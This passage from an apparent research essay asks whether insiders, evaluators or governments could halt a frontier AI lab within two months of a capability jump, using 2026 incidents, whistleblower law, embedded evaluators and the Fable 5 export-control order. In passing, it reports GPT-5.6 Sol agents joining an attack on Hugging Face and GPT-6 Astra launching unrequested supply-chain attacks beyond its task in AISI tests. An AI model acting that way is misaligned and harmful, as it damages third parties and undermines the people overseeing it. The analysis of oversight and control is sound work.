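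With a two-month window, the result depends on when the count starts. If it starts on 27 June, OpenAI took 28 days, not far from the 21 assumed earlier for insiders, and had a month to spare. If it starts in late May, the company finished on the last possible day, or four days late if the leftover version found on 29 July matters. The wider training pause began between day 55 and day 70, so if that was the necessary response, OpenAI might have missed a two-month window too. With a one-year window, it would have had at least nine months left on any of these counts.

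Two months would also have been tight for outside evaluators. METR's six working days were spread over 18 calendar days, from 29 July to 16 August. If evaluators needed 18 days to understand a jump, the 34-day estimate based on METR's pace would rise to 46. In this case they also started late, because they had to wait for OpenAI's agreement, which came on day 18 after the break-in began. Their last visit ended on day 36. With the 14 days assumed earlier for a decision and the 7 for carrying it out, their response would have ended on day 57, just inside the two months. If the decision had waited for their published report, the response would have ended on day 67.

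OpenAI stopped the model between 25 July and the investigators' first visit, so the investigators' work could not have sped up that decision. This partly supports the strong claim, since nobody outside OpenAI could have shut down the research model in those weeks. But the same dates undermine the claim's other half, which requires insiders to respond in time.

These figures come from a security incident, not a fast takeoff. The research model was not improving itself while OpenAI investigated, so each day of delay mattered far less than it would during a jump. As with the incidents compared earlier, a jump would have no victim to report it, though staff might notice it sooner.

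The case is also a poor test of how insiders worried about catastrophic risk would act. The people who decided on 27 June were on call for security problems, and OpenAI does not say what they thought about that risk. If the alert had reached a worried alignment researcher, they might have pressed harder for a stop. The case covers only one company in one summer, and another lab might have connected the warnings sooner or missed them.

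OpenAI has since changed its procedures, so its next response may be faster. It now aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule covers the monitors that read models' reasoning and actions, and the June alert came from a different tool. But if a similar rule had applied on 27 June, staff would have had to stop the test two weeks before the attack, because they already knew the alarm was real. They would not have needed to decide first whether a message board run by AI agents was dangerous.

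## Whether people outside the company can act

OpenAI wrote its new alert rule for its own staff, who will also decide whether an alarm is real. If they misjudged a jump, or their leaders overruled them, any further response would have to come from outside the company. The strong claim that only insiders can act fails if even one outsider could act within the window, including one who learned of the jump from an employee.

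### Warnings from employees

In *AI 2027*, a leaked memo ends the deadlock, and one argument for taking a job at a lab is that an employee could give a similar warning. Critics of this argument agree that somebody should be able to give one, but doubt that it would be a new recruit. Junior employees see less, an employee can usually give only one warning, and the warning works only if outsiders find the evidence clear.

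A lab that fears leaks will restrict its most sensitive information to senior researchers, and more strictly as the stakes rise. Some lab employees say privately that they would blow the whistle on an imminent danger, and a new recruit is unlikely to see more than they do. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 supports this view. But seniority did not help anyone foresee the Hugging Face breach, since the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board that other staff had found.

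A whistleblower seldom gets a second chance. Even if the law stops a company from firing them, the company can move them away from sensitive work. They have a reason to wait for better evidence, and may wait too long. If the window for action is two months, an employee has to speak by day 32 to leave enough time for a government with emergency powers. Insiders who understand the jump by day 10 have about three weeks to collect proof. If they needed 32 days to understand it, as long as Anthropic took to correct its account of the break-ins, they would be ready on day 35, three days too late.

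The danger may also not become obvious at any single moment. During a jump, the evidence might be a set of test scores, or a colleague's remark that the new model had done a month's work in an afternoon. An official without technical advisers could not easily tell this from ordinary enthusiasm, and an employee who waits for unmistakable evidence may never get any.

### Protection for people who speak out

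Until 2024, former OpenAI employees could lose a lot of money for criticising the company. *Vox* reported in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. *Vox* then published company documents containing such terms, one of which had his signature. Within days OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from the promise.

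This helped people who had already left. In June 2024 thirteen current and former lab employees raised a broader problem in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Those laws may therefore not protect an employee who warns about a jump in capability, since it need not break any law.

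California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior if they reasonably believe that their company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report, and an employee can sue if it does.

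The protection does not cover an engineer on a product team who notices a jump, unless they can point to a breach of the law. Nor does it cover reports to a journalist or an outside evaluator. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, so an employee would hear back about twice before a two-month window closed. A court can compensate a researcher later but cannot restore the access they lost during the jump. The Attorney General may receive the report and can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, but the law gives no power to halt a model.

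Korbak was in contact with METR, and Balesni with Greenblatt. SB 53 protects disclosures only to certain recipients, and neither METR nor Greenblatt is one of them, so the law would have been little help to Korbak or Balesni, whatever OpenAI's real reasons for firing them.

### What outsiders can now see

Lab employees have access to the lab's models, data and code, resources such as computing power and internal tools, and information about how the lab trains its models and what it plans next. They also have some influence over decisions, and they work under constraints such as confidentiality agreements, friendships and shares in the company. A lab can give outsiders some of these without the others, and labs have done so for years. OpenAI has let outside groups test early checkpoints since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies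 provided their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR designed the exercise to recur at intervals, regardless of release plans, so an outsider could notice a jump in a model that is never released.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to GPT-6 Astra before its release and tested it with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, so it could see abilities that customers can't. The Next Web reported on 28 September that Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs in a simulated network. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its task. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent.

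OpenAI had reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. In AISI's hacking exercises, however, Astra was 4.6 times as likely as Sol to overstep. Both results can be true, because an ordinary coding task gives a model far fewer opportunities to attack anything. But a reader who had seen only OpenAI's comparison would have thought Astra was safer in this respect.

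AISI therefore had access that most of OpenAI's staff may have lacked, and it understood something important, but it had much less influence. The results became public 25 days after OpenAI began to release the model. AISI may have shared them with the company earlier, but it has no legal power to delay a release.

### The embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are meant to have closer access than other outsiders. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside assessors the access of an employee, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. The team's six members received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic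 grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers. In the lowest, groups such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and may publish without permission. Only METR is in the top tier, where Anthropic's staff may talk to evaluators as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

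One of the exceptions that matters for a jump is that employees may not share details of a model's architecture, the basic design that determines how information moves through it. OpenAI's Astra showed that a change in architecture can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. If Anthropic made a similar change, METR might see its effects in the model's behaviour before anyone was allowed to tell METR the cause.

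OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out what each will do:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and ask whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
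- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's tests of alignment after training.

These assignments are shorter and narrower than the September promise suggested. Transluce agreed to six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the team will have relevant code, data sets, training-run results and intermediate checkpoints, but only for agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but it agreed not to do so merely because the material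 was unfavourable. It can also limit the evidence Apollo publishes to support its conclusions.

| Part of an employee's position | METR's team at Anthropic | Apollo's team at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, except customer data and some architecture details | Agreed models and periods |
| Resources | Company hardware, office, internal tools | A place on site for four months |
| Information | Conversation with staff, as a colleague | Approved staff only |
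| Influence | Reports without prior approval | Independent conclusions, sometimes with less evidence |
| Constraints | Redactions in narrow categories | Withholding for technical, security or property reasons |

Evaluators are in some ways better placed to object than employees. Anthropic requires them to hold no equity in the company, whereas an employee who calls for a halt may be lowering the value of their own shares. Evaluators can also publish criticism without resigning first. But they have no authority to stop anything, so they have to persuade the company or get the public to put pressure on it.

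Safety researchers criticised OpenAI's terms at once. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack channels. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried employee therefore cannot warn the assessors confidentially, even though they work in the same building. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they may ask to speak to other staff.

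In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. By the end of November, Anthropic had a team in place with close to an employee's view, while OpenAI had signed four agreements for limited pilots.

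Neither company could have arranged this during a jump. At OpenAI's pace, assessors invited on the day of the first sign of a jump would have received their contracts five days after a two-month window closed. Evaluators can therefore help only if they already have access when a jump begins.

Even then they may have too much to read. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. Anthropic had made a comparison with bank examiners, but Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with decades of practice. His objection is strongest for slow, scattered faults, such as the safety filters that Anthropic failed to run for eleven months. A jump would be harder to miss, and six people who talk to colleagues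 every day might well hear about it. They would then have to drop everything else to find out what had happened.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Governments are the outsiders with the power to compel a lab, and the American government used it within days of Anthropic releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That Thursday, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic, told the White House that people might be able to get round Fable 5's safeguards. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* cites a person who said Jassy was one of several technology leaders to raise concerns.

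Officials, including the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei argued that the weakness was narrow. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received an export-control order, and officials reportedly gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that the Commerce Department sent the order in a private letter. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

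The order barred foreign nationals anywhere from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned the next day.

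The earlier estimate allowed 35 days for a government with powers ready to respond. In this case, the US government responded three days after the model's release and about one day after Jassy's warning. Most of the time saved came from spending less time understanding the problem. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models, including some of its own and OpenAI's, and found that they could do the same.

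Anthropic had an interest in making the flaw look small, though it also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. If its account is right, officials forced a product used by hundreds of millions of people off the market because of an ability that other products already offered. A government can evidently act before it understands the risk, which would help during a real jump in capability but do harm in a false alarm.

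The case also weakens the objection that a warning needs unmistakable evidence, because officials acted on a technical report whose importance the developer disputed. But the person who brought it to them ran one of the largest companies in the world, and Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon for labelling it a supply-chain risk. An unknown researcher warning about a company on better terms with the administration might wait much longer to be heard.

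Testing before the launch had not produced the warning. Anthropic says that the American government, AISI and private groups had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. A business partner's experiment on a model already in use changed the government's mind. If the jump came in a model used only inside a lab, there would be no such partner to test it.

Export controls are also a poor tool for stopping a lab from using a model internally. Fable 5 became unavailable to everyone only because Anthropic could not tell its customers' nationalities. But a company knows its employees' nationalities, so if it received the same order about an internal model, it could exclude its foreign staff and let the Americans continue. This would slow the work, but it could also remove some of the people most likely to object.

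The government's influence over OpenAI's next release had the same limit, affecting who could buy the model but not how OpenAI used it. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). About two weeks later, agents running on Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face from inside OpenAI.

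### Powers that officials hold or might get

The White House accord, a voluntary agreement that Trump and six executives signed in September, gives officials no new power to stop a model. It may put more outsiders inside labs, as OpenAI's programme suggests, but an auditor who discovered a jump in capability would still have to ask the company to act.

The European Commission has much stronger powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

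Recalling a model does little if the lab never sold it. Kwon and Casper thought the Act probably covers systems that a company uses itself, so the Commission might order a lab to reduce the risk from an internal model. But the Commission would first have to learn of the model without inspectors on site. It would also have to enforce its order against a company whose computers and staff are mostly in another country. The Commission's powers are only a few months old, and the lab's lawyers could dispute each of these points for more than two months.

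States act more slowly still. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, about four months after the Hugging Face breach, which the Attorney General called one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

In its June statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. The federal bill it later circulated privately suggests what process it had in mind. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary would need a court order to halt training. According to Wiblin's description of the leaked draft, the government would have to show an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would decide the matter anew, without deferring to the regulator's expertise.

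A stop order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it. METR's study of Anthropic's research pace took eleven weeks, so an order granted on the day such a study began would expire 32 days before the study ended. Wiblin adds that the draft covers only a "present or impending" risk, so a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction in the following year might not qualify.

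Explaining how and when a catastrophe would happen is the hardest part. If officials noticed a jump in a week and took two more weeks to understand it, they would have 32 days for the legal case and still have a week to carry out the order. If they took 32 days to understand it, as Anthropic's staff did with the break-ins, they would have only 14 days for the legal case. A prepared government might manage that if a judge would hear the case at once. It would need the lab's staff or evaluators to supply most of the explanation.

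The draft would also bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluation or report incidents, which would undo most of the laws that California, Illinois and New York have passed. Another clause is meant to take away states' power to halt a dangerous model, but a drafting gap leaves it without effect. Anthropic offered to rewrite this part to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but as of Wiblin's account it had not offered to let them order a halt.

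Wiblin accepts that Anthropic has good reason to fear broad federal discretion because of how the administration has treated it. His simplest remedy is to let state attorneys general petition the same court, so that a halt would not depend on one official. The June order supports both sides, since it shows how quickly an administration can act when it does not have to convince a judge, and how little it has to prove.

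### Who could act within two months

Based on evidence from 2026, the fastest route combines an employee's warning with a government order. The table below adds the times observed that year to the times assumed earlier for insiders, counting days from the first sign of a jump.

| Who acts | How | Day of response |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Insiders understand the jump by day 10 and warn officials, who move as fast as in June | 11 |
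| Commerce Department | The same warning, but officials take the 28 days assumed earlier | 38 |
| Commerce Department | Nobody warns officials, who hear at a public announcement 42 days after first internal use, as with Mythos Preview, and act in 3 more | 45 |
| Evaluators already in the lab | They work at the pace of METR's visits to OpenAI, and the company agrees to act | 46 |
| California's Attorney General | A lawsuit, as after the Hugging Face breach | about 120 |

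The 11-day figure is ten days shorter than the insiders' 21 because this route skips persuading the company's leadership. It is also the most optimistic figure, since it assumes an employee would get a hearing as quickly as Jassy did. The route still works at 38 days. It fails if nobody inside speaks and the lab never announces the model. Officials may then learn of the model from a risk report months later.

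METR's team at Anthropic could probably notice a jump and explain enough of it in time. Any response would then depend on Anthropic's leaders, or on public pressure after a report. The assessors at OpenAI could do the same only for models and periods their agreements cover. AISI could test a model quickly if the lab handed it over, but would have to leave the decision to others. The European Commission could act in time against a product on sale, but probably not against a model that had never left an American lab.

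The American government is the only outsider that could compel a lab to respond within two months. Its quickest tool was designed to keep technology from foreigners, so an order to stop a training run outright would need a different legal basis. Officials would have to find that basis, and perhaps defend it in court, while the run continued.
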